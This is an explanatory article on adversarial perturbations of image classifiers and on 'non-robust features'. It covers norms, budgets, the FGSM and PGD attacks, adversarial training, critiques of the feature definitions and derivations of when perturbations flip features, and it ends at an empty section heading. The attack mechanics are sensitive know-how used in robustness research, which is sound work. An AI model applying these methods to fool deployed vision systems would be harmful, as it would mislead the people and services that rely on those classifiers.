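# Why small input noise can reverse non-robust image features, and how they differ from the features people recognise

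## Images as numbers, and changes too small to see

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label such as "dog" or "ship". Today's accurate classifiers are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts the very large set of numbers inside a network until the network correctly labels a collection of example pictures. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a picture's pixels, computed to make the classifier return a wrong label. The change is often too slight for a person to see, even when comparing the two versions.

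Researchers have studied this effect in neural networks since 2013 and still disagree about part of the cause. In an influential paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that ordinary photographs contain patterns that predict the correct label, but that a tiny change to the pixels can turn these patterns into evidence for a different label. They call these patterns non-robust features. A classifier that has learned to use them will be accurate on ordinary pictures and easy to fool with altered ones. People, who recognise a dog by its ears and fur, seem to manage without them, though how sharp this difference is remains open to debate.

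### Pixels, features and labels

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels. Each pixel holds three whole numbers, for red, green and blue, which usually run from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (the most the format can store). A picture 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and a 224 × 224 picture is a list of 150,528. Researchers often divide these numbers by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, and write *x* for the whole list.

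A feature, in the sense Ilyas and colleagues use, is any function *f* that turns the list *x* into one number. The average of all the blue values is a feature. So is a score for how furry the picture looks, which is their own example, and which would take a far more complicated function. A neural network computes many features in its successive layers, and its last step is simple: it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If there are only two possible labels, coded +1 and −1, the sign of the total gives the answer:

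$$C(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(b + \sum_f w_f \cdot f(x)\Big)$$

Here $w_f$ is the weight on feature *f* and *b* is a constant. A positive term in the sum is evidence for the label +1, and a negative term is evidence for −1. With more than two labels, the network computes one total per label and returns the label with the largest total. The two-label case is easier to write down, and using it doesn't change anything important.

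A feature's correlation with the correct label *y* is the average of *y · f(x)* over many images. The product is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs, so the average measures how well they agree. Ilyas and colleagues first shift and rescale each feature so that its mean is 0 and its mean square is 1; otherwise a feature could score highly just because its values are on a larger scale.

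Four invented images make this concrete. Cats have the label +1, ships have −1, and the feature is furriness.

| Image | *y* | *f(x)* | *y · f(x)* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-haired cat | +1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Hairless cat | +1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Ship hung with rope | −1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Bare steel ship | −1 | −1.4 | 1.4 |

The products sum to 2.4, so the correlation is 0.6. Furriness is still worth using, even though it points the wrong way on two of the four images. Suppose someone alters the pixels so that the score drops by 0.7 on both cats and rises by 0.7 on both ships. Every product falls by 0.7, and the correlation becomes −0.1. After this sign flip, a classifier would do better on average to count furriness as evidence for "ship" than for "cat". Whether a *small* change to the pixels can shift a feature that far depends on the feature, and it probably can't for anything a person would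 call fur.

### How big is a change?

A perturbation, written δ, is a list of the same length as the image, and the altered image is *x* + δ. To call δ small one needs a norm, which is a rule that assigns a single size to the whole list. Two norms do nearly all the work in this field:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. If δ changes three values by 3, −4 and 0, its ℓ∞ norm is 4 and its ℓ2 norm is 5.

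An experimenter fixes a budget ε, the largest norm a perturbation may have. The most common budget for small pictures is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm (papers also write it as 0.031, or just as 8). Under this budget, a red value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Such small changes cause trouble because every value in the picture can change by this much at once.

A budget means little without its norm, because one change can be larger than another in the ℓ∞ norm but smaller in the ℓ2 norm. On the 0-to-1 scale, switching one value in a 32 × 32 picture from 0 to 255 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 1, the maximum, and an ℓ2 norm of 1. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8 steps instead gives an ℓ∞ norm of only 0.031 but an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74.

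### Ostriches and gibbons

Most of the experiments use one of two collections of labelled images, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), with 5,000 training and 1,000 test images per class. According to *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), its makers kept an image only if it had one dominant object that a viewer could easily identify. The version of ImageNet that researchers used for an annual competition has about 1.5 million images in 1,000 classes, according to *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020). Some of the classes are as narrow as "Chesapeake Bay retriever".

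Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the discovery and coined the term "adversarial examples". They took a picture that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change, measured by the ℓ2 norm, that would make the network assign that label. They always found one that was hard to see. In their best-known figure, a network trained on ImageNet labels altered photographs of other things as "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 such images was 0.0065 on a 0-to-1 scale, which is less than two steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

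They also found that a perturbation made for one model tends to fool another model trained separately, which is called transfer. On handwritten digits, perturbations made for one small network caused a second network of a different size to misclassify 20.3% of images. Somewhat larger random noise caused no errors in the second network, because random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out. Some perturbations also fooled networks trained on an entirely separate set of images, so the effect could not be an accident of one training run.

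The most famous picture in the field came a year later, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A network called GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After they added a faint pattern that looks like television static, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Training a network relies on a loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label, and calculus shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase that loss. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every value by the same tiny amount, ε, in the direction that would increase the loss, using a single step instead of a long search.

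Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats that step. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard tool. PGD starts at a random point within the budget around the image and moves every pixel value a small fixed amount in whichever direction increases the loss. It then moves any value outside the budget back to the edge, recomputes the directions and repeats the process for perhaps seven or twenty rounds. PGD can miss perturbations that a better search might find, so accuracy measured under PGD is only an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the worst perturbations within the budget.

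### Two ways to train

Standard training adjusts the network only to be accurate on unperturbed images. The trained network is typically very accurate on those images but fails on perturbed ones. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, trained an 18-layer network this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small images of things such as frogs and trucks, and tested it with AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks. Its standard accuracy, on untouched test images, was 91.67%. Its robust accuracy, the share it still classified correctly under attack, was 39.15% at a budget of 1/255, 6.46% at 2/255 and zero at 8/255. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports a similar result on a collection of face photographs, where AutoAttack reduced a network's accuracy from 95.8% to zero at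 a budget of 0.031.

Adversarial training uses an attack such as PGD to perturb the training images throughout training, and adjusts the network to classify the perturbed images correctly. Mądry and colleagues used it to train a CIFAR-10 network to 87.3% standard accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy at 8/255. The same architecture had reached 95.2% on ordinary images after standard training. The method has improved slowly since then. The top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has 93.68% standard and 73.71% robust accuracy. It dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first.

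### Within the budget, or invisible?

The panda example has shaped how people talk about the subject, but it is slightly misleading. Goodfellow and colleagues matched their ε to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) put it below that step, so that an ordinary PNG file could not store the altered panda. A budget of 8/255 allows changes of up to eight such steps.

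Anyone can check whether a perturbation is within the budget by subtracting one image from the other and computing the norm of the difference. Whether people can see the perturbation also depends on who is looking, on what screen, for how long, and how much they know about what to look for, so the norm alone does not determine whether it is imperceptible. Adding 8 to every value in a grey photograph makes it a little brighter, while adding and subtracting 8 on alternate pixels, in a chessboard pattern, gives it a fine grid. These two perturbations have identical ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms but look different. Shifting a detailed photograph one pixel to the left can change many values by far more than 8, yet hardly anyone would notice.

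Many papers use the two ideas interchangeably. Mądry and colleagues were more careful. They chose the ℓ∞ budget as a stand-in for visual similarity and said better notions of similarity were still needed. Elsayed and colleagues rejected imperceptibility as part of the definition. In their main experiment, they allowed changes of up to 32 steps, which people could plainly see, and required only that someone with unlimited time would still name the same animal.

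Redgrave and Czajka recruited 330 people online and showed each of them 50 bird photographs, some untouched and some perturbed at budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255. People almost always missed the perturbation at 1/255, but spotted it more often than not at 4/255 and over 80% of the time at 8/255. They had seen examples beforehand and were looking for perturbations, so a casual viewer would probably catch fewer. Even so, it is hard to keep calling 8/255 invisible as a general rule. On the same collection of birds, a budget of only 1/255 cut the accuracy of a 50-layer network with standard training from 73.72% to 0.15%.

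The threshold also seems to depend on the material. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), which perturbs faces and paintings to stop image generators from imitating them, treats changes of 4/255 as imperceptible, though most of Redgrave and Czajka's viewers could spot changes of that size on birds. Some recent work no longer claims that its perturbations are imperceptible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes its perturbations at 8/255 as small and within budget, and says that a minority are visible on close inspection. They averaged 0.067 on LPIPS, a neural-network measure of visual difference, compared with 0.074 for trimming two pixels off the picture and resizing it. *RAID* (2025), a set of perturbed images for testing detectors of AI-made pictures, has average LPIPS scores of 0.09 at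 8/255 and 0.40 at 32/255, and does not call any of the perturbations imperceptible.

Scores like these only roughly reflect what people see. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several measures of image change with people's judgments. No pixel norm, including ℓ2 and ℓ∞, matched those judgments, and neither did a structural similarity index or a distance computed inside a neural network, as LPIPS is.

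## What makes a feature useful, robust or non-robust

Ilyas and colleagues sort features by measuring each one's correlation with the label twice, first on ordinary images and then on versions altered, within an allowed limit, to weaken that correlation as much as possible. They need the second measurement because the first doesn't show what happens when someone alters the pixels.

### Three definitions

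The setting has two labels, +1 and −1. Pairs of an image *x* and its label *y* come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, meaning all the pictures the classifier might meet, in the proportions in which it meets them. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over that distribution. A feature *f* is ρ-useful, for some number ρ > 0, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big]\ \ge\ \rho .$$

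This is the correlation from the table of cats and ships, but calculated over the whole distribution instead of four images. Furriness scored 0.6 there, so it is 0.6-useful. It is also 0.5-useful, since ρ is only a lower bound. If a feature *f* correlates negatively with the label, then −*f*, the same function with its sign reversed, is useful.

The second definition brings in an adversary. A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if

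$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma .$$

Here Δ(*x*) is the set of perturbations allowed for the image *x*, typically every δ whose norm is at most ε. The infimum (inf) is the lowest value that *y · f(x + δ)* takes or approaches over that set. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, calls the left-hand side the feature's robust usefulness.

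The infimum is inside the average, so the adversary picks the worst δ for each image and its label before the average is taken. If the infimum were outside, a single δ would have to serve for every image. The earlier change to the furriness scores, down 0.7 on the cats and up 0.7 on the ships, treated each image separately. If the adversary instead had to use one pattern that shifted every score by the same amount, the ships' products would gain whatever the cats' products lost, and the correlation would stay at 0.6.

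A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ bounded away from zero, but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. Requiring ρ to be bounded away from zero excludes features whose correlation with the label is too weak to matter.

### The sign flip

The condition "for any γ ≥ 0" includes γ = 0. A feature fails the test at γ = 0 only if its robust usefulness, *R*, is below zero, and it then fails at every larger γ as well. The condition is therefore equivalent to *R* < 0, which means that under the worst perturbations, the feature correlates negatively with the correct label. The sign flip is part of the definition, so it needs no separate demonstration.

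A feature can count as robust even if an attack removes nearly all its value, for example by lowering its correlation from 0.6 to 0.05. A feature with *R* exactly zero is neither robust nor non-robust. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) close this small gap in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* by counting every useful feature that isn't robust as non-robust.

What people in the field often call "flipping a feature" changes only the input *x*, and with it the number *f(x + δ)* and that number's relation to the label. The phrase can suggest that something inside the classifier changes, but the function *f* and its weight stay as training left them. The true label also stays fixed, by stipulation. The formula keeps the original *y* next to *x* + δ, on the assumption that the budget is too small to turn a cat into a ship. On the ship hung with rope, the furriness score rises from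 0.2 to 0.9. A network that treats furriness as evidence for "cat" still gives it the same weight, but now has much more of this evidence. On untouched images the correlation is still 0.6.

The correlation is an average, so it can turn negative while the feature still has the right sign on some images. After the attack, the four products in the cats-and-ships table are 0.7, −0.9, −0.9 and 0.7, which average −0.1. The long-haired cat still scores as furry, and the bare steel ship still doesn't.

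Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, count the share of images on which *f* has the right sign instead of averaging magnitudes. They call the feature useful if that share is better than guessing, and non-robust if the worst-case share is zero or close to it. The two definitions can classify the same feature differently. Furriness has the right sign on two of the four images, which is no better than guessing, so it is not useful by their definition.

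The infimum is taken for each feature separately, but someone attacking a real network must choose one δ per image that works against the whole weighted sum. The δ that does most harm to one feature may leave another untouched, so two features can both be non-robust even if no single perturbation flips both. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition closer to practice, using the δ that most increases the network's loss within a budget of 4/255. A feature that predicts class *c* is non-robust if, on the perturbed images, it correlates with some other class instead, which extends the idea of a flip to more than two labels.

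### One feature, two budgets

Whether a feature is robust depends on the set Δ(*x*), and therefore on the budget. In an invented example, a classifier must tell planes (+1) from trucks (−1). On the 0-to-1 scale, the blue values average exactly 0.6 in every plane picture and exactly 0.4 in every truck picture. Subtracting 0.5 from the average blue value and dividing the result by 0.1 gives a feature that is +1 on every plane and −1 on every truck, so its usefulness is 1, the highest possible.

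Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, no perturbation can move the average blue value by more than ε. Moving every blue value by ε in the same direction achieves exactly that (as long as none is already at its limit). The feature therefore moves by at most 10ε, and its robust usefulness is

$$R(\varepsilon) = 1 - 10\,\varepsilon .$$

At the common budget of 8/255, *R* is about 0.69, so the feature is robust. Raising the budget to 32/255, with the same planes and trucks, lowers *R* to about −0.25 and makes the feature non-robust. The switch happens at ε = 0.1, or roughly 25 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. *R* can never rise as ε grows, because a larger budget only adds perturbations to choose from.

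Something similar seems to happen in real networks. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. To estimate how much each perturbation altered patterns that predict the label, they checked whether it also changed the answers of four networks trained in the same way from different random starts. The attacks needed a budget of about 32/255 to alter such patterns substantially, notably more than with standard training. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the figure was 16/255. A claim that a network relies on robust features is therefore incomplete without the budget and the norm.

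### Goh's mixture

Goh looked for useful, non-robust features among the simplest candidates, weighted sums of pixel values. The task was to separate trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10, and the sums he tested were the main directions along which those pictures vary. When the noise was limited by its ℓ2 norm, the directions made of fine detail were both less robust and less useful. No direction was both clearly useful and clearly non-robust, so Goh combined directions to build features that were.

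One way to construct a non-robust feature is to discard every direction above a certain level of robustness and add up the rest, giving each the sign that agrees with the label. Each remaining direction predicts the label only weakly, but their sum predicts it well, and a small perturbation can reverse that sum. This is close to what Ilyas and colleagues seem to have in mind.

The other construction causes trouble. Take a feature *r* that is useful and robust, and a feature *n* that is useless and fragile, and blend them. Some invented numbers: *r* has a correlation of 0.8 with the label, and perturbations within the budget barely move it. *n* has a correlation of zero, and perturbations can push it up or down by 1. The two are uncorrelated with each other. Let

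$$f = 0.6\,r + 0.8\,n ,$$

which keeps the mean square at 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. On ordinary images, the usefulness of *f* is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, all of it from *r*. Under attack, the adversary pushes *n* the wrong way on each image and subtracts 0.8, which leaves about −0.32. By the definition, *f* is a useful, non-robust feature. Yet everything in it that predicts the label is robust, and everything the adversary changed was noise. Goh calls this cross contamination, and describes a definition that separates it from the genuine article as an open problem.

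In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agree that the definition includes such mixtures, but argue that their experiments rule them out. In the relevant experiment, they perturbed each training image until a network assigned it a particular wrong class, the same one for every image of a given true class. They then relabelled the images to match and trained a new network on them. If the first network's fragile features had all been mixtures like *f*, the perturbations would have flipped only the useless part *n*, leaving the predictive part *r* still indicating the original class. The new network would then have learned to connect *r* with the wrong label and done badly on ordinary images. In fact, networks trained this way classify ordinary images well above chance.

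The argument is good, but Ilyas and colleagues overstate it a little when they write that their results preclude such constructions. The experiment refutes the idea that mixtures are the full explanation. A network could use some contaminated features alongside genuine ones, and a new network would still learn something from the relabelled images.

There is also evidence that contamination happens in trained networks. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) studied the weights that each neuron acquires in standard training. A large part of each neuron's weights was already robust, but it was mixed with a small component that hardly responds to any single ordinary picture and responds strongly to a perturbation designed for it. Adversarial training mostly removed that component and kept the rest. They proved this for two-layer networks on artificial data and found evidence of the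 same pattern in deeper networks on CIFAR-10. This matches Goh's recipe only loosely, but in both cases adding something to a robust feature makes it fragile.

Superposition, a network's encoding of more features than it has neurons, would contaminate features in another way. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that an adversary can attack a feature through unrelated features that overlap with it. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write out what the network reads when it looks for feature *j*:

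$$\text{reading}_j = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i) .$$

Here $a_j$ is the strength of feature *j*, and each $v_i$ is the direction in which the network stores feature *i*. The sum is the leakage from every other feature whose direction isn't at right angles to $v_j$. On ordinary images few other features are active, so the leakage is small, but an adversary can slightly activate many of them at once. In a toy network with room to store every class separately, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that the same feature can be robust or non-robust depending on how a network encodes it. They claim only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, and don't rule out other causes.

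### Nakkiran's twin

Nakkiran (2019) raises the other, more radical objection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calling the definition vacuous. Under it, every distribution has non-robust features, because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on the data distribution.

Such a twin can be built from the blue-average feature, *f*, which is robust at a budget of 8/255, with *R* of about 0.69. The twin, *f′*, equals *f* on every real picture of a plane or truck. On any other image, *f′* is −1 if a real plane lies within the budget, +1 if a real truck does, and 0 otherwise. (No image can be that close to both, since their average blue values differ by 0.2.) Raising one blue value in a real plane by a single step moves the average off exactly 0.6, so the result isn't a real picture and *f′* changes from +1 to −1. The twin has a usefulness of 1, just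 like *f*, but a robust usefulness of −1.

The trick works because the definition allows any function, including one that behaves absurdly on inputs that are not real pictures. If any useful feature exists, a non-robust one exists too, whatever the pictures look like. Saying that a set of images contains useful, non-robust features therefore gives no information about the images. Nakkiran wanted an intrinsic definition, one that depends only on the geometry of the data and not on the family of classifiers or the particular training sample, but knew of no satisfactory one.

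The construction also runs in reverse. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes lie in standard image collections. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the two closest images with different labels are 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, or about 54 steps, against a usual budget of 8. When classes are at least 2*r* apart, a robust and perfectly accurate feature exists, and for two classes Yang and colleagues give it explicitly:

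$$f(x) = \frac{\operatorname{dist}(x,\mathcal{X}^-) - \operatorname{dist}(x,\mathcal{X}^+)}{2r} .$$

$\mathcal{X}^+$ and $\mathcal{X}^-$ are the sets of all images with each label, and dist is the distance to the nearest member. On a real image, *y · f(x)* is at least 1. A perturbation of size ε lowers it by at most ε/*r*, which is about 0.3 with the CIFAR-10 figures. The formula depends on every image that could occur, but the measurements cover only the images in the collection, so this doesn't provide a way to train a classifier. But if the classes really are that far apart, a perfectly accurate robust feature and a perfectly accurate non-robust one both exist, and data alone can't determine which of them a classifier will use.

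Engstrom and colleagues answered most of Nakkiran's comment, including its perturbations that fool only one network, but not the charge of vacuity. Elsewhere in the same discussion, they conceded much of the point by clarifying that data may admit useful, non-robust functions that not every model learns, and that some may be learnable only by certain architectures. In another reply, they describe a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and call it certainly robust at ε = 0.1. They presumably meant that the adversary can change the feature's value by at most 0.1, in which case the claim holds. The feature's values on real cats and dogs don't establish that it is robust, as the twin shows.

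Nakkiran is right about the definition as written. It becomes informative once someone specifies which functions count as features. In their experiments, Ilyas and colleagues count only the numbers in the last layer of a trained network before the final weighted sum. This list is finite, and each entry has a definite robust usefulness, which may be positive or negative, so the claim that some are negative can be tested. However, "features of the data" now means features that a certain kind of network learns from the data.

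Tsilivis and Kempe define the list of features in a way that depends less on the particular network. For an infinitely wide network trained in very small steps, the result of training has an exact formula. The formula depends on a fixed measure of similarity between images, the neural tangent kernel, which the architecture determines before training starts. Applied to the training images, the kernel splits the network's prediction into a sum of separate functions, which Tsilivis and Kempe take as the features. For cars and planes from CIFAR-10, they found both robust and non-robust useful features, and the leading ones looked much alike across seven kernels. These features still depend on the architecture and the training sample, so they aren't intrinsic in Nakkiran's sense, but Tsilivis and Kempe didn't choose them for being fragile.

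Crawford and colleagues restrict the definition to "data features", which correlate statistically with the data distribution. Taken literally, this doesn't exclude Nakkiran's twin, which correlates with the distribution as well as the original does. Their measurement is more useful because it tests whether a perturbation affects separately trained networks. We have no reason to expect these networks to share the same arbitrary, absurd behaviour on inputs unlike real pictures, so a perturbation that changes all their outputs has probably altered something they learned from the data. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between such perturbations and ones that exploit a bug in a single network.

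*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a stricter definition of "useful", under which a feature must also help networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden patches of a picture. Li and colleagues made versions of CIFAR-10 that kept only robust or only non-robust features, trained networks on them in four ways, and compared the accuracy with what the original images gave. In the worst of the four, the robust version retained 79% of the original accuracy and the non-robust version 31%. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts peculiar to training with labels. But they had extracted both versions from networks trained with labels, which may have biased the comparison. Besides, the original definition requires only that a useful feature predict the label, which a pattern can do without helping to fill in a missing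 patch.

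## How many tiny pixel changes reverse a correlation

The blue-average feature had a robust usefulness of 1 − 10ε, which falls linearly as the budget ε grows and crosses zero at ε = 0.1. Every feature that is a weighted sum of pixel values behaves this way. Goh gives the general formula, which has a short derivation.

### The formula for a weighted sum

Let *a* be a list of weights, one for each value in the image, and let *a·x* be the sum of every value times its weight. Goh shifts the pixel values so that each one averages zero over the data, then divides the sum by its typical size:

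$$f(x) = \frac{a\cdot x}{\|a\|_\Sigma}, \qquad \|a\|_\Sigma = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(a\cdot x)^2\big]} .$$

The Σ in the subscript is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each pixel varies and how pairs of pixels vary together. Here, $\|a\|_\Sigma$ is the root mean square of the weighted sum. Dividing the sum by it gives *f* a mean square of 1, as the definitions require.

Now add a perturbation. The sum is linear, so *a·(x + δ)* is *a·x* plus *a·δ*, and

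$$y\cdot f(x+\delta) = y\cdot f(x) + \frac{y\,(a\cdot\delta)}{\|a\|_\Sigma} .$$

The adversary cannot change the first term, so it makes *y (a·δ)* as negative as possible. The best δ for this depends on the image's label but not on the image itself.

How negative it can get depends on the norm. Under an ℓ∞ budget, every value can move by ε independently of the others. On an image with the label +1, the adversary lowers each value that has a positive weight and raises each value that has a negative weight. On an image with the label −1, the adversary does the reverse. Each value then contributes −ε times the absolute size of its weight, and no contribution works against another. Under an ℓ2 budget, the adversary does best by changing each value in proportion to its weight. In general, the lowest possible value of *y (a·δ)* is $-\varepsilon\|a\|_*$, where

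$$\|a\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\|\le 1} a\cdot\delta$$

is the dual norm, the furthest that a perturbation of size 1 can push the sum. If the budget uses the ℓ∞ norm, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, which mathematicians call the ℓ1 norm. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Dataset Learning*, prove the ℓ∞ case in one line from Hölder's inequality, which caps *a·δ* at $\|a\|_1\|\delta\|_\infty$.

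Averaging over all images gives Goh's formula:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \rho - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma} .$$

Here ρ is the feature's usefulness on ordinary images. For the blue average, the weights add up to 1, so $\|a\|_*$ is 1, and the root mean square is 0.1, so the slope is 10.

Setting *R* to zero gives the budget at which the sign flips:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{flip}} = \frac{\rho\,\|a\|_\Sigma}{\|a\|_*} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,y\,(a\cdot x)\,]}{\|a\|_*} .$$

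The root mean square has cancelled out, and this has a consequence that is easy to miss. Suppose the weighted sum averages +*m* on one class and −*m* on the other, with a standard deviation of *s* within each class. The usefulness is then $m/\sqrt{m^2+s^2}$, which is close to 1 whenever *m* is much bigger than *s*. The flip point is $m/\|a\|_*$, and *s* doesn't appear in it. So usefulness depends on how the gap between the classes compares with the feature's own spread, while robustness depends on how the same gap compares with the adversary's reach, $\varepsilon\|a\|_*$. A feature is highly useful and still reversible when

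$$s \ll m < \varepsilon\,\|a\|_* .$$

The gap can be tiny, and the feature will still predict the label almost perfectly on ordinary images as long as the spread is even smaller.

### Ten thousand weak pixels

A gap can end up large beside its spread because many faint signals have been added together. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built an artificial data set that works this way. Each label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each "image" is a list of *d* + 1 numbers:

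$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1) .$$

The first number, the strong pixel, equals the label most of the time, with probability *p*. The others are weak pixels. Each is drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an average shifted slightly towards the label, by η. Tsipras and colleagues suggest *p* = 0.95 as an example and note that η = 3/√*d* is large enough for what follows. With *d* = 10,000, η is 0.03.

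A single weak pixel is nearly worthless. Its sign matches the label 51.2% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. But averaging all 10,000 of them keeps the lean at 0.03 and divides the standard deviation by √10,000 = 100, bringing it down to 0.01. The average now sits three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign is right 99.9% of the time. (Wu and colleagues, who use the same data, mention a single weak pixel as an example of a classifier that is 99% accurate. That must be a slip.)

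An adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 2η = 0.06 can change each pixel by up to 0.06. Every weak pixel has a positive weight in the average, so the adversary moves all of them by 0.06 in the direction opposite to the label. The formula gives the following results.

| Feature | Sign right, ordinary | Usefulness | Flip point | Usefulness at ε = 0.06 | Sign right, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
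| Strong pixel | 95% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 95% |
| One weak pixel | 51.2% | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 48.8% |
| Average of 10,000 weak pixels | 99.9% | 0.95 | 0.03 | −0.95 | 0.1% |

One weak pixel and the average of 10,000 have the same flip point, so averaging leaves the signal as fragile as it was. Averaging does shrink the spread around the signal, which makes it useful enough for a classifier to rely on. The strong pixel is less accurate than the average on ordinary images, but an adversary with this budget can only lower it from 1 to 0.94, which doesn't change its sign.

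The perturbation moves each weak pixel by only 6% of that pixel's standard deviation. Afterwards, the weak pixels follow the distribution $\mathcal{N}(-\eta y, 1)$, which is exactly the distribution they would have in an ordinary image from the other class. They now indicate the other class instead of being uninformative noise, so a classifier that relies on their usual correlation with the label will predict the wrong class.

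In this model, a trained classifier would rely on the weakly correlated features. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if η is at least 4/√*d* and *p* is at most 0.975, a standard linear classifier (a support vector machine) has over 99% standard accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy at ε = 2η. They also prove that no classifier can have both accuracies near 100% on these data. They checked part of this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where a standard linear classifier gave weight to pixels only weakly correlated with the label. They note that some of those weights may come from chance patterns in a limited training set.

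The flip point can be much smaller for images with more pixels. If η shrinks as *d* grows, so that the average stays 99.9% accurate, the flip point is 3/√*d*. That is 0.054 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.008 for the 150,528 values of a larger photograph. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) uses a version with a lean of 10/√*d* and a budget of 20/√*d*, which depend on *d* in the same way.

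### Random noise of the same size

Small noise can reverse a feature if it is chosen to do so, but random noise of the same size is very unlikely to. If the budget stays at 0.06 but a coin toss decides whether each weak pixel goes up or down, every pixel moves exactly as far as before. The average, however, now shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.06/100 = 0.0006. It would need to shift by 0.03, or fifty standard deviations, to reach zero. The accuracy of the average drops from 99.865% to 99.863%.

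To shift the average by 0.03 with any regularity, random changes would have to be about 3 per pixel instead of 0.03, a factor of 100, which is the square root of the number of pixels. Even then, the noise wouldn't reverse the feature as defined. Coin-toss noise pushes the average towards the correct label as often as away from it, so for a linear feature the mean of *y · f(x + δ)* stays at 0.95 however large the noise gets. More noise takes the feature's accuracy down towards 50%, but only changes aligned with the weights can make its correlation with the label negative.

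The pixel changes don't need to be aligned perfectly. If a share *q* of the weak pixels moves against the label and the rest move with it, the average shifts against the label by 0.06 × (2*q* − 1), which exceeds 0.03 once *q* is above three quarters. An adversary can therefore get nearly a quarter of the pixels wrong and still flip the feature. Choosing each pixel's direction at random gets only about 50% right, give or take half a percentage point, which is too few to flip it.

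By this reasoning, training on random noise shouldn't protect a network, and Goodfellow and colleagues tested this. They trained one digit classifier with noise that randomly added or subtracted ε at every pixel, and another with noise that took a random value between −ε and ε at each pixel. Perturbations from a single gradient step fooled the first on 86.2% of images and the second on 90.4%, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

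### When pixels vary together

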